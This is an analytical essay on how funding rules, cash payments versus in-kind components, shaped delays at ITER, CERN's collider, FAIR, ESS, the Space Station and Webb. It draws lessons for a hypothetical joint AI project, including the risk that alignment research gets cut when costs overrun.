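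Bigot died in May 2022. In June his interim successor proposed an updated schedule, which the Council firmly rejected. Pietro Barabaschi took over in October. He had run the European agency in 2015 and knew the quarrel from the agencies' side. He ordered the first module out of the pit, renegotiated the large assembly contracts to fit the new sequence of work, and gave the agencies access to the centre's progress reports and to shared software for schedules and documents. He also restored the deputy director-general posts that Bigot had abolished, which pleased the members.

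Bigot removed those posts to improve ITER's management, and Barabaschi later restored them for the same purpose, so the exact structure of senior management was probably not very important. But both directors drew the agencies into shared work and set money aside for changes.

Barabaschi proposed that the regulator grant permission in stages. ITER would make a more detailed safety case before each new phase of operation, based on what it had learned in the previous one. Barabaschi reports that ITER and the regulator have re-established constructive relations, but ITER still needed to submit a dossier on the vessel in 2026 before it could get permission to weld. Under the new plan, crews put all nine sectors in place before welding them simultaneously, so the lack of a permit has not stopped them from installing modules, though it could delay them in 2027.

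Spears and colleagues credit Barabaschi with a schedule based on realistic data and free of the political pressure behind earlier ones. ITER published the handbook containing their chapter while he was in charge, so their praise is somewhat less credible. Their criticism of earlier managers is more convincing because it includes details that embarrass ITER, such as the 2028 simulation.

### Improvement with the same seven members

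Article 18 requires assessors to examine management, including whether it is efficient for the size of the staff, so it is not surprising that they found too many managers. Nobody asked Madia's team how much of the delay came from technical difficulty. Their findings are still worth taking seriously, because an Indian team had raised many of the same issues in 2011 and a design dispute stopped work on the foundations for eight months.

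The reforms are closer to an experiment, because performance improved while the membership stayed the same. Russia remains a member despite its invasion of Ukraine and the European Union's sanctions. Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for the EU, which relies on Russian expertise and technology for a project it now considers strategic. Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) reports that Alain Becoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, said in December 2026 that the project would be impossible without Russia, which supplies components that no other country makes. He was speaking at a congress in St Petersburg and may have been tactful, but the contracts also suggest that ITER depends on Russia. Russia is making parts of the heat-exhaust system, and ITER has turned to Russia and Japan for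 dozens of extra gyrotrons, the microwave generators that heat the plasma, to meet the 2024 baseline.

Countries also still claim jobs at ITER. The same week, the head of Russia's Kurchatov Institute said that Russians would take several management posts there under an agreement with the project, the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported.

If ITER became faster with the same seven members, its pace can't depend only on the number of members, and particular rules must matter too. The easier dates in the 2024 baseline may explain why ITER's schedule index improved, but not why it did a record amount of work in 2024 or assembled modules faster.

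Better management is only one possible reason for those gains. Crews had practised on the first module and had used the repair period to check their instructions. ITER bought a second machine for tilting components upright, so crews could prepare them in parallel. The magnets, which had taken about 17 years to make, were complete. Any large project probably speeds up when its parts arrive and its workers have done the job before. The 2015 design freeze is better evidence that a rule had an effect, because the drawings followed within months and practice can't explain much of that speed.

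Even with better data, the comparison could not rule out that having seven members slowed ITER. The number of members stayed constant, so it cannot explain a change in pace, but it can still affect how fast the project moves overall. A seven-member ITER is faster with good rules than with bad ones, but a single country might have been faster than both. The record since 2015 is also mixed. Bigot's reforms brought several years of good reports, and then the project missed its main date by nine years. Barabaschi's reforms have a shorter record so far.

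Governance by seven parties probably did its clearest damage by slowing reforms. The Indian team reported in 2011, and by 2012 several Council members doubted that Motojima could deal with the delays. The Council received Madia's assessment in late 2013 but did not install a new director-general until March 2015. Once someone had the authority to introduce the reserve fund and the design freeze, doing so took only months.

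## Paying cash to a central laboratory or delivering components

ITER's central designers and its seven agencies argued mostly over parts that the designers specified and the agencies paid for. CERN largely avoids such disputes over its accelerators because it designs them and places most of the contracts itself, using its members' cash. But the record only partly fits the idea that delays depend mainly on whether members contribute cash or components. If they did, cash-funded machines would finish roughly on schedule, and late projects would be waiting mainly for their members' components.

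When ITER needs a component, the central organisation draws up a contract, called a Procurement Arrangement, for one member's agency to do a defined piece of work. According to the European Commission's *Mid-term progress report in accordance with Article 5b of the Council Decision* (2019), the agency earns credits when it reaches agreed milestones. The credits reflect a nominal value that the members agreed in advance, regardless of the actual cost. If a magnet has a nominal value of €100 million and costs €150 million, the member gets credit for €100 million and must pay the other €50 million itself. This rule protects members from one another's overruns. The members' cash contributions cover central tasks such as design, assembly and operation.

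CERN's cash rule applies to its accelerators much more than to the detectors that record the collisions. Separate collaborations of universities and institutes build the detectors and raise their own funds. CERN paid 14 to 20 percent of the material budgets of the Large Hadron Collider's four main detectors, according to Cid Vidal's *LHC Cost*.

### One design change under both rules

ITER's 2024 baseline changed the armour on the first wall, the panels that face the plasma, from beryllium to tungsten. Tungsten has a much higher melting point, and Europe's agency expects it to simplify the safety case. Barabaschi reports that by then factories had finished more than half of the shield blocks that hold the panels, and manufacturers had completed several full-scale prototypes in beryllium. The new armour changes the position of the panels, so the designers are making each type thicker or thinner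 to fit the existing blocks. Manufacturers have to test tungsten samples while already producing the steel and copper parts of the same panels.

At ITER, a change like this begins with the central designers. This one also needed the Council's approval because it was part of a new baseline. The central organisation then has to agree new specifications with each agency that supplies the affected parts, and each agency has to renegotiate with its manufacturers. An agency whose costs rise can ask for compensation from the reserve fund created in 2015. If the fund does not cover the increase, the agency's government pays the rest. The delay affects everyone, since other members' finished parts sit in storage and the central organisation keeps paying its assembly staff. In its latest audit of Europe's agency, the European Court of Auditors warned that the new plan had increased the agency's legal,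 technical and financial risks, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

If CERN had to make the same change to an accelerator, its engineers would approve the new design and its buyers would amend the contract. CERN would pay the manufacturer and cover the cost of the delay from its common budget. The members would get involved only if CERN could not afford the change.

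Suppose a change costs €5 million and saves the project six months, each worth €2 million. A laboratory that pays for everything would spend €5 million to save €12 million, so it would go ahead. Suppose instead that the reserve fund is empty and an ITER agency has to pay the €5 million, while the members share the €12 million saving in proportion to their construction costs. If Europe's agency paid, Europe, with 45.6 percent, would save about €5.5 million and gain slightly overall. If South Korea's agency paid, South Korea, with 9.1 percent, would save €1.1 million and lose almost €4 million overall. Korea's agency would therefore have good reason to object to a change that benefits the project as a whole.

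### Where parallel suppliers help

The same division of work helped ITER get its superconducting wire. The magnets with the strongest fields use niobium-tin strand, and before ITER the world produced about 15 tonnes of it a year. ITER needed almost 700 tonnes, or about 47 years of production at that rate. Six agencies bought strand from nine suppliers, who raised output to as much as 100 tonnes a year and delivered all of it in about eight years. Each of the six governments had a reason to build up its own industry. A central buyer with enough cash could also have ordered from nine firms, but it might well have chosen two or three cheap ones.

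Strand is fairly interchangeable once it has passed its tests. If one of nine equal suppliers delivers nothing for a year, the project loses a ninth of that year's output, and the others may be able to make up some of it. A late delivery matters much more for the vacuum vessel. South Korea and Europe divided its nine sectors between them, each sector has its own place in the ring, and the welders can't close the ring until the last one arrives. If each sector independently had a 90 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance of all nine arriving on time would be 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39 percent.

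The vessel would have had nine sectors even if a single country had built it. Dividing the sectors between countries adds the problem of matching edges made in different factories, and it makes a late sector harder to move to another manufacturer. A central buyer could move one by changing two contracts, but at ITER two governments would have to agree to the move and decide how to share the credit.

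ITER divided the work on its 54 heat-exhaust cassettes even more finely. Japan makes the outer targets, Europe the inner targets and the cassette bodies, and Russia the domes. All of these go to China for assembly, and the finished cassettes then go to France. In Barabaschi's 2025 account, the first outer target was due in early 2026 but the first inner target only in 2027, so Japan's earlier delivery could not speed up completion of the first cassette.

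### The collider that cash built

CERN's Large Hadron Collider is the obvious test of whether cash prevents delay. In 1996 the member states cut CERN's budget, with Germany pressing hardest for the cut, according to Physics Today's *CERN grapples with LHC cost hike*. Around that time, the staff association warned that the collider's budget was draconian. The collider was then due to start in 2005.

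In September 2001 CERN revealed that the project would go over budget. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) put the excess at 850 million Swiss francs. The cost of the accelerator alone had risen by about a fifth, to 3.7 billion francs, and Physics World blamed the magnets. Digging the cavern for one of the detectors also cost more than planned. Luciano Maiani, CERN's director-general, admitted it was a bad time to ask governments for more money.

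So CERN found most of the money internally. It postponed the start to 2007, spread payments for the collider until 2010 and cut other research. It decided to run two older accelerators less and then switch them off for at least a year from 2005, and it moved some of their engineers to the collider. Physics Today traced the two-year postponement to problems in industry, but the extra time also helped CERN pay.

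An external committee chaired by Robert Aymar, then in charge of ITER, reviewed the crisis. CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002) reports that the committee found the collider technically sound but saw "serious weaknesses" in cost control, contract management and financial reporting. For instance, CERN had left staff salaries out of its cost calculations, which distorted its choices between doing work itself and paying contractors. Having a single buyer did not guarantee accurate cost accounting.

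Aymar later became CERN's director-general. CORDIS's *CERN's Large Hadron Collider on schedule* reports that he expected the collider to start in early summer 2008. Beams circulated that September, about three years after the original date, and an accident then delayed the first collisions.

A three-year delay is far shorter than ITER's eighteen, but the funding rule doesn't explain all of the difference. CERN was an established laboratory that already had a tunnel, a staff and a chain of smaller accelerators to feed the new one, whereas ITER had to create an organisation and a site while designing its machine. The clearest benefit of cash was that CERN could shift money and people between projects without asking governments to renegotiate who supplied what, though this worked only because CERN had other projects to cut. Michel Spiro, a French physicist on CERN's scientific policy committee,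 found it "a bit frightening" that such a creative laboratory would concentrate on one project until 2010.

### The upgrade now under way

CERN shut the collider down at the end of June 2026 to turn it into the High-Luminosity LHC, which will produce many more collisions. *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation* (Conover, 2026) gives 2030 as the planned restart. CERN's *Longer term LHC schedule* (2024) lists final equipment tests from January 2030 and first beam in June, 47 months after the last beam.

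These dates, which CERN presented to its Council in September 2024, are about a year later than in the previous plan. CERN delayed the start of the shutdown by seven and a half months and made the shutdown about four months longer. Lamont, in *Updated schedule for CERN's accelerators*, attributes the later start mainly to the upgrades of the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS. The pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine had disrupted work on the upgrades, and a new particle tracker for ATLAS was on the critical path. According to CERN Courier's *Revised schedule for the High-Luminosity LHC* (2024), the later start gives the detector teams more time to develop and build their equipment.

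CERN's own contracting also caused problems. Workers have to drill 28 vertical holes to connect new underground galleries to the collider's tunnel. CERN first allowed six months for this, cut that to two in 2021 to improve the schedule, then returned to six after problems with the tender and advice from specialists.

So most of the delay came from the detectors, which independently funded teams build, and the rest probably came from work that CERN buys. This may support paying cash, but the detectors are also more novel than the drilling, so difficulty could explain the same pattern. The drilling also took CERN three times as long as it had allowed, which counts against the idea that a central buyer plans realistically.

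Because it had cash, CERN could pay for faster work. The drilling is on the critical path of the shutdown, so slides from a project meeting (CERN, 2024) propose a contract with financial incentives for bidders who can do it faster. ITER's central managers can't offer a manufacturer such a bonus when an agency holds the contract.

### Three projects with mixed funding

FAIR, a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt, has used both cash payments and delivered components, and has had trouble with both. Germany pays about 70 percent of the cost, and Russia, India, Poland and several other countries share the rest. In 2005 prices, the estimated cost doubled from €1,027 million in their 2010 treaty to €2,066 million by 2019. The German government explained in *Kostensteigerungen und Bauverzögerungen beim Bau der Beschleunigeranlage FAIR* that it could not give a figure in current prices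 because it did not know what its partners' components actually cost.

The project first stalled over its buildings, for reasons unrelated to members' components. Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, reported in *weitere Entwicklung der Planungen für den Beschleunigerkomplex „FAIR“ in Darmstadt* (2017) that planning almost stopped in 2014, mainly because of a dispute with the planners over their fees. The building department was also badly short of staff, with only eleven people until 2016, and the auditors faulted the research ministry's supervision. The estimated cost of the buildings rose from €493 million to €729 million. When the project asked its funders for a first €158 million towards the extra costs, four of the nine foreign partners made no binding promise, which left a gap of €38 million.

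Later, deliveries of accelerator components determined how soon FAIR could be finished, according to the managers' assessment cited in PKF Fasselt's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2024*, the company's annual audit. In July 2024 FAIR's council let the managers buy up to €15 million of cooling equipment that Poland was supposed to supply, and €2 million of power cables that India was supposed to supply. FAIR and Poland later agreed that FAIR would buy two more items on the open market. If a Polish firm wins that contract, Poland can ask for it to count as a Polish contribution.

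These purchases are the best evidence in the comparison that contributions in kind can cause delay, because the same project, with the same partners, switched to cash out of concern for its schedule. But paying cash did not make the suppliers reliable. FAIR GmbH's *Bilanz zum 31.12.2025* lists magnets that FAIR ordered itself among the most critical components of 2025, alongside an Indian and a Polish contribution.

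Cash can also fail to arrive. Russia's payments to FAIR are blocked, so only about €78 million of the €94 million the council approved for commissioning in 2026 is available. The managers have had to choose which tests to do first. At the end of 2025 they still planned the first experiments for late 2027 and experiments using the main ring for late 2028. A fire in February 2026 damaged the older accelerator that is meant to feed the new one.

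The European Spallation Source (ESS), a neutron laboratory in Lund, Sweden, receives about €600 million of its construction budget, or 30 percent, in kind, according to ESS's *In-Kind Contributions*. Until December 2021, it planned to be complete in late 2025. In November 2025, the University of Tartu's *Estonia is the first country to fully deliver its in-kind contribution* (2025) announced that Estonia had become the first of the thirteen members to deliver everything it owed in kind.

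The official explanations for the delays, however, mostly cite causes other than late components. Science|Business' *Spiralling bill for huge EU research neutron project sees schedule slip* lists the prices of concrete, steel, staff and earthquake insurance as causes of an early overrun. In 2021 the laboratory announced a two-year delay, costing about €550 million, and blamed the pandemic and "technical challenges", according to Research Professional News' *Pandemic and “technical challenges” blamed for delay to construction of neutron source*. Those challenges could include late components. In 2023 the managers expected to fire the beam at its target in May 2025. Slides from April 2026 (ESS (2026)) show that this had not yet happened, and mention a power event and damage to a part near the target.

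Experience at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a reason not to read too much into Estonia's lone success. Slides by Kozielski (2017) list 78 in-kind contributions from 21 institutes in nine countries, worth €585 million in 2005 prices. Only 22 were formally complete at the end of 2017, although the laser had opened to scientists that September. The institutes had delivered the main hardware, including 800 superconducting cavities, but staff were still collecting the documents. Other members of the Spallation Source may likewise have delivered almost everything important.

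### Why governments send parts

A government that sends components can show its parliament which factories the money went to. The European Commission counted organisations in at least 20 EU countries that had received contracts or grants from Europe's ITER agency. France pays a fifth of Europe's construction contribution, and its companies get the largest share of the work. The Spallation Source argues instead that contributions in kind give it direct access to the expertise of some 40 institutions.

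Countries that deliver components also gain skills they would not get by paying cash. Both Europe and Japan learned to make ITER's main magnet coils, which weigh about 300 tonnes each. In Europe three suppliers handled different stages of production, while in Japan two suppliers each managed the whole process. It probably took extra time for more than one group to learn such a difficult job, but as a result more than one group can now make the coils.

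Critics of contributions in kind tend to compare them with the same amount of cash, which members may not be willing to give. Suppose a project needs €10 billion of work and its members would contribute €1 billion a year in total. If everyone paid cash, it would take ten years. If the members providing half the total will contribute only components, and a quarter of the components' value is lost to duplication and bad coordination, the project gets €875 million of useful work a year and takes about eleven and a half years. If it insists on cash and loses those members, it gets €500 million a year and takes twenty years.

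CERN's upgrade is a compromise in which the common budget pays for most of the accelerator and partners add components worth about 107 million francs (CERN (2024)). These components, which include magnets from the United States and special cavities from Britain and Canada, amount to less than a tenth of the project's $1.5 billion budget. CERN and a member state split the cost of a component roughly in half, while a non-member pays all of it (Bruning, Di Girolamo and Rossi (2017)). This brings in countries that do not pay into the common budget as members, and CERN keeps control of most of the contracts.

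### The two rules in an AI project

A joint AI project could copy CERN by collecting money from its members and spending it at one site. It would buy the chips, build or rent the data centre and hire the researchers. If its engineers found that the next model needed chips with more memory, they could change the next order. If the project copied ITER instead, one member would supply chips, another a data centre with its electricity, and others data, while all would second staff. Changing the chips would then require an agreement with the government that had promised the old kind, perhaps because its own industry makes them.

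Chips of a single type resemble ITER's strand. If a tenth of them came late, the project could start training on the rest, though the run would be slower. A data centre is more like the vacuum vessel, because the chips are useless until it has power and become outdated in the meantime. Data is somewhere in between, as the project could replace most of it, though perhaps not one member's medical records or scientific archives. Seconding researchers would extend ITER's problem with posts to research, since a member could insist on a place for its own candidate or call a key researcher home.

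Members who wanted to contribute in kind could limit delays by adopting FAIR's remedy from the start. Their agreement could set a date after which the project may buy a missing item itself at the member's expense.

A cash-funded project would have a different weakness, because its managers could cover overruns by cutting research. CERN covered part of the collider's overrun this way. If chips or electricity cost a joint AI project more than planned, its managers would also look for something to cut, and alignment research would be easy to cut unless the members had reserved money for it in advance. The project could then finish late and still have done less alignment research than planned.

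## A risk analysis of the Space Station's dependence on Russia

The Space Station's partners build and pay for their own parts, so each depends on the others' governments for funding. In the late 1990s the Russian government often failed to provide it, and a module that all the other partners needed reached orbit more than two years late. In 1998 an American task force estimated how long each of ten risks could delay the Station. Its estimates allow a rough comparison between delays that came from Russia and delays that the United States caused.

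### Why NASA invited Russia

NASA turned to Russia partly to recover time lost to an American spending limit. During a redesign in 1993, NASA's planners expected a permanent crew by 2001 or 2002 if annual spending could peak at $2.8 billion or more. The Clinton administration limited spending to $2.1 billion a year, so NASA delayed the date to September 2003.

That history comes from the NASA Advisory Council's *Report of the Cost Assessment and Validation Task Force* (1998), by a seven-member team under Jay Chabrow. NASA expected Russian help to bring the end of assembly forward by 15 months, to June 2002, and so save $1.5 billion. It hoped to save another $1 billion because Russia would supply a first module and a crew lifeboat. After subtracting the cost of adding a new partner to the programme, it projected a net saving of $2 billion.

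In 1994, GAO estimated that Russian participation would cost NASA $1.8 billion, cancelling nearly all of the claimed saving, according to *Space Stations*, a briefing for Congress (Smith 2003). In 1998, a NASA official conceded that having Russia as a partner had added $1 billion to the cost.

The United States also had diplomatic reasons for working with Russia. It wanted Russia to stop exporting missile technology and to keep its aerospace workers in peaceful jobs. Those aims and the Station's orbit made Russia hard to drop when it fell behind. NASA had tilted the orbit more steeply to suit launches from Russia's base in Kazakhstan. This reduced the cargo the Shuttle could carry by more than 12,000 pounds per flight, and NASA was counting on 13 Russian assembly flights to make up for it.

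### How the Service Module fell behind

Russian firms built the Station's first module, Zarya, and the Service Module, later named Zvezda, which the first permanent crew needed. NASA paid for Zarya, and the Russian government paid for the Service Module. Zarya could steer the Station at first, but the Service Module would take over that job and add the engines that keep the Station from slowly losing altitude. Harwood (2000), in *Zvezda module finally launched to space station*, reported that by the time the Service Module flew, its delay was holding up half a dozen other major components.

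The module was originally due to launch in April 1998. GAO reported in 1997 that NASA began to worry about Russian funding in late 1995, but the Russian government kept promising to solve the problem. Russia did not admit until autumn 1996 that the module would be late, and the following year the partners agreed on an eight-month delay. NASA's right to break deadlocks among the partners did not help, because Russia never disputed that it owed the module but failed to pay for the work on time.

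Chabrow's task force reported that the Russian government allocated about $300 million to its part of the Station for 1997, most of it through promissory notes. A decree abolished such notes in August, before the space agency had received all the money, and left about $80 million unpaid. In January 1998 President Yeltsin ordered the government to pay the rest by mid-February, but $45 million was still unpaid at the end of March. Some suppliers held back parts of the module until the agency paid them.

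These sums were much smaller than the cost of a delay. The task force estimated that a two-year delay, which it considered the most likely, would cost $3.3 billion because NASA would have to keep paying staff and contractors across the programme. That is almost $140 million a month, so the missing $45 million equalled the cost of about ten days of delay.

NASA eventually paid the Russian space agency $60 million in 1998 in exchange for storage space and 4,000 hours of crew time, and it planned to pay another $100 million in 1999, according to GAO. But in 2000 Congress banned most such payments unless the president certified that the Russian agency had not passed missile technology to Iran. A country can therefore support a poorer partner in a joint project only as long as its own politicians allow it.

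Meanwhile the launch date kept slipping. RussianSpaceWeb lists successive targets of April 1999, July, September to November, and the turn of the year. The module did not leave its checkout facility near Moscow until May 1999. Two failures of the Proton, the type of rocket that was to carry it, then caused further delay. SpaceRef reported that investigators traced the failures to manufacturing problems. Russia launched the module on 12 July 2000, 27 months after the original date.

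Zarya's record suggests that money was a bigger problem than Russian engineering. Compared with the schedule from September 1997, Zarya launched five months late, in November 1998, and the Service Module launched 19 months late. The comparison is imperfect because the Service Module also had technical problems.

NASA also relaxed its safety requirements for the late module. The requirements allowed at most a 2.4 percent chance of debris puncturing it over 15 years. GAO told Congress in March 2000 that the chance was 25 percent with the existing shields. NASA accepted the higher risk until crews could add more shields in orbit, which it planned to complete in 2004. One reason was that the extra shields would have made the module too heavy to launch. Haste was another, as NASA had argued that it should keep the launch date because nothing else could do the module's job.

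### Ten risks and two totals

Chabrow's task force started from the September 1997 plan, in which assembly would finish in December 2003. For each of ten risks, it estimated how many months completion could slip in the best and worst cases.

| Risk | Best case (months) | Worst case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian Service Module | 4 | 24 |
| Russian supply and refuelling flights | 3 | 9 |
| Testing and delivery of flight hardware | 3 | 12 |
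| Joint tests of modules, early assembly | 2 | 6 |
| Software integration | 2 | 6 |
| Crew training | 2 | 6 |
| Crew return vehicle | 6 | 18 |
| Joint tests of modules, later assembly | 3 | 6 |
| American laboratory | 2 | 6 |
| Complexity of assembly in orbit | 3 | 12 |
| Root-sum-square total | 10 | 38 |

The entries are mostly expert judgement. For the Service Module, the best case was a four-month delay caused by late funding, late parts and testing. In the worst case, Russia would never deliver the module, and the United States would need 24 months to prepare a substitute. The supply flights have a separate row because the Station regularly needs fuel. The plans required Russia to launch 14 crew and supply craft a year, but it could make the electronics for only nine or ten and was launching about six.

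To get the totals, the task force squared each number, added the squares and took the square root:

√(24² + 9² + 12² + 6² + 6² + 6² + 18² + 6² + 6² + 12²) = √1,449 ≈ 38 months

The best cases give √104, or about 10 months. The task force preferred this method to simple addition because it expected only some of the risks to cause delays. It considered the most likely delay to be 24 months, midway between the totals.

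Russia's share of the 38 months can be put anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds, depending on how it is calculated. Without the two Russian rows of the table, the worst case is √792, or about 28 months, so removing them saves 10 months. But those two rows alone give √657, or about 26 months. Both calculations are correct, because the parts of a root-sum-square total add up to more than the total. For example, risks of three and four months combine to give five, so removing the four-month risk saves only two months, although that risk alone would cause a delay of four. Dividing the total in proportion to the squares gives Russia 45 percent, or about 17 months.

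Even that range rests on a doubtful method. Engineers normally use root-sum-square to combine independent errors, which partly cancel out because they can be positive or negative. Delays don't cancel out this way. If the ten tasks follow one another, their delays add up to 105 months in the worst case. If all ten run side by side with no time to spare, only the longest delay matters, and the worst case is 24 months. The correct total depends on the order of the work, which the formula ignores. The task force also noted that it had already reduced some entries to allow for overlap, so the formula may discount that overlap twice.

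The risks were also linked. A shortage of money in Moscow would probably delay both the Service Module and the supply flights, so their worst cases could add up to 33 months instead of 26. But a late Service Module would give programmers and trainers more time, which could hide any delays in their own work.

Some of the other eight rows also include delay from working with partners. The task force thought that software was harder to integrate because programmers in several countries were writing it for hardware that also came from several countries. Russian and American trainers used different methods and had not agreed on a joint programme. So the 28 months that remain without the Russian rows are not all due to American problems, though the table doesn't show how much of that delay came from working with partners.

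The task force's worst case also excluded the withdrawal of a partner and long interruptions after a rocket failure. Yet the task force expected 93 launches and put the reliability of the world's better rockets at about 92 percent, which implies about seven failures. *Statement of Robert J. Polutchko* (Polutchko, 2001), testimony by a member of the task force, reports that the task force put the odds of finishing the station within three years of the planned date at only 70 to 30. Even by that estimate, a delay of 38 months was not an extreme outcome.

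The forecast nevertheless did well at first. By early 2001, NASA expected to finish in April 2006, a delay of 28 months. Then the Columbia accident happened, which was the sort of event the task force had excluded. The American segment was not finished until May 2011, more than seven years after the date in the 1997 plan.

### Delays that began at home

The American part of the Station also had problems, and the annual spending limit made them worse. Spending on a development project normally rises to a peak and then falls. Under a flat limit, Polutchko explained, managers who ran into a problem could pay to fix it only by postponing other work. The postponed work then cost more and disrupted whatever depended on it. For example, NASA put off ordering spare parts to save money in the busiest years, and manufacturers sometimes had to restart production lines they had already shut down.

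The later *Report by the International Space Station Management and Cost Evaluation Task Force* (2001) concluded that NASA was in effect using the schedule as a reserve. Managers stayed within each year's budget by moving work into the next year, and few kept track of the total cost. A purely American station with the same annual budget limit would have had the same problem.

Boeing, the main contractor, was $27 million under budget in January 1995 and $355 million over it in July 1997. GAO blamed late drawings, late parts, rework, subcontractors and mistakes. NASA refused to pay Boeing a performance fee for one six-month period, but the overruns continued. By March 1999 Boeing expected to finish $986 million over budget. In 2002 GAO attributed much of the later increase in the Station's cost to poorly defined requirements and changes in content.

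It is harder to tell who is responsible for software delays. Programmers cannot fully test their code until the hardware arrives, and if the hardware has a fault, changing the software is often cheaper than rebuilding the part. Delays caused by late or faulty hardware are therefore often recorded as software delays.

The delay to the American laboratory, Destiny, is similarly hard to interpret. Destiny flew in February 2001, 21 months later than the 1997 plan, a slightly longer delay than the Service Module's. But it had to wait for the Service Module, so its launch date does not show when it would otherwise have been ready. In 1998 the task force expected Destiny's own problems to make it three or four months late, and the Russian delay was long enough to hide a delay of that size.

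### Restored tests and diverted research money

The first Russian delay had the clear benefit of giving NASA time to connect modules on the ground and test them together. NASA had proposed these tests in 1994 but later dropped them from the contract to save money. When the Service Module slipped by eight months, NASA postponed its own launches but held Boeing to most of its delivery dates. It used the time between delivery and launch to bring back the tests, so engineers could look for faults between modules while the hardware was still easy to reach.

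NASA set aside only $15 million for the tests at first, while eight months of delay, at almost $140 million a month, cost about $1.1 billion. The tests were a good use of a delay that had already happened, but they would not have justified causing one. They covered only the early modules. In April 1998 NASA still had no definite plan for joint tests of the later modules, although the task force thought those needed testing at least as much.

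To help pay for protection against Russian shortfalls, NASA moved $110 million out of the Station's research budget, expecting to replace it in later years. Officials told GAO that they could postpone the research spending because assembly was late. So the delay added costs and also made the research money seem unneeded for the time being. Preliminary assessments suggested that NASA might have to postpone some research and some investigators' work. Managers of a joint AI project could make the same argument for postponing spending on alignment research if the model the researchers were waiting to study was late.

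Russia was not the only reason for such transfers. NASA had already moved $462 million from science to the Station's development between 1996 and 1998, and it planned to pay back only $350 million of that. The IMCE Task Force estimated that by 2001 the research budget could buy 40 percent less than NASA had originally planned. The total had hardly changed in dollars, but NASA had spread it over more years, inflation had reduced its value, and $400 million had gone to work on the Russian station Mir. NASA did protect some research from the first delay by adding two Shuttle flights for experiments.

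### Columbia and the value of a second partner

On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing its crew, and NASA grounded the other Shuttles. Russian Soyuz craft then carried crews to and from the Station, and Russian Progress craft carried supplies. The Progress could deliver much less than the Shuttle, so the partners cut the Station's crew from three to two. NASA had earlier estimated that just running and maintaining the Station would take two and a half crew members, so little time was left for research. But the Station stayed inhabited, as Smith reported that May, because of Russia, whose late module had earlier delayed the project.

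Construction stopped, however, because only the Shuttle could carry most of the remaining pieces. One section of the Station's main truss had been at the launch site since July 2000 but did not fly until September 2006, a delay that NASA attributes to the accident. The previous section had flown in November 2002, so the American interruption lasted almost four years, longer than the Service Module's whole delay.

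Assembling the Station required both Russian modules and American Shuttles, but either a Shuttle or a Soyuz could carry a crew. If each country's contribution were available 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, both would be available 81 percent of the time and at least one would be available 99 percent. A second partner therefore makes a project less reliable if the project needs both partners' contributions, and more reliable if either one is enough.

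### When the slowest partner sets the pace

A joint project moves at the pace of its slowest partner when the others cannot go on without that partner's component and nobody else can supply it in time. The length of the delay matters less than whether the others have to wait, as Russia's laboratory module Nauka shows. In early 2001, the partners still planned to complete the whole Station, including Russian laboratories, by April 2006. Nauka did not launch until 2021, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Proton launches Zvezda*. That delay was far longer than the Service Module's, but crews had been living and working on the Station since November 2000, and the other partners could finish and use their own laboratories while Russia waited for Nauka.

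Backup capacity can remove this kind of dependence, but it costs money. In 1999 NASA estimated the cost of protecting the Station against Russian failures at about $1.2 billion. This included $261 million for a temporary control module and changes to Zarya, in case the Service Module was delayed further. Another $730 million was for a permanent American ability to raise the Station's orbit and deliver supplies. The rest was $160 million in actual and planned payments to Russia.

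The temporary module was probably worth buying. Each month of delay cost almost $140 million, so the module's $261 million price equaled the cost of about two months of delay. If the module could save a year in an emergency, it was worth buying as long as the chance of needing it was at least about one in six. Given the state of Russian funding in 1997, the purchase was reasonable, even though the Service Module reached orbit before NASA had to use the temporary module.

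The permanent propulsion module was a much worse purchase. NASA thought it might need the module by early 2002, so it began building before it had settled the requirements. GAO found that by April 2000 the estimated cost had risen from $479 million to $744 million and the launch had slipped by almost two years, to July 2004. NASA spent $97 million and 19 months on this design before rejecting it, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Space Station Propulsion Module* (2001).

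A second design would have cost $1,558 million over its lifetime and would have left the Station for six months at a time to be refuelled and repaired on Earth. By then the Service Module was in orbit and a Progress had refuelled it, so the main remaining danger was a shortage of supply craft. The inspectors thought NASA could cover such a shortage more cheaply, for instance with the temporary module it already had. NASA cancelled the project in March 2001.

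A backup costs least when it already exists, but NASA had to develop its own to guard against Russian delays, and that backup was late too. A joint AI project could probably rent computing power if a member's data centre was late, provided that suppliers had enough to spare. The project would be much more exposed to delays if one member controlled the only source of its chips.

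## What the James Webb Space Telescope's delay bought

Webb launched 90 months later than NASA had planned in 2009, although NASA and its main contractor, Northrop Grumman, controlled most of the work. Europe and Canada supplied instruments and a rocket, so we can compare foreign and American hardware under one lead agency. Unlike ITER, Webb is finished and working, so we can also ask whether the extra years made it more reliable.

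### Whose hardware was late

Under NASA's 2011 plan, all four scientific instruments were due by September 2012. In December 2012, GAO reported that Canada had delivered its instrument and guidance sensor, built as one unit, on time. The mid-infrared instrument, built jointly by Europe and the United States, had arrived one month late without disrupting the tests. NASA expected the other two, a European spectrograph and an American camera, to be at least 11 months late.

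Even the problems with the late European spectrograph were partly American. The part that holds its optics had cracked, and ESA's contractor was slow to rebuild the instrument around a spare. But some of its tiny shutters also failed to close, and those came from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which manages Webb. The American camera had badly soldered wires. Canada's instrument arrived on time, but it had a motor that might have failed early in space, so the Canadians had to redesign it after delivery.

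Two other faults affected instruments from several partners. Infrared detectors from a single vendor were degrading in three of the four instruments, and a valve was leaking in the cooler Northrop Grumman was developing for the fourth. By late 2012 the instrument package had used 18 of its 26 months of schedule reserve, the spare time kept for surprises.

None of these instruments determined the launch date. NASA and its contractors finished assembling and testing the instrument package and the telescope's optics, as separate units, in March 2016. From 2017 the launch was waiting for the spacecraft and its sunshield, which Northrop Grumman was building in California.

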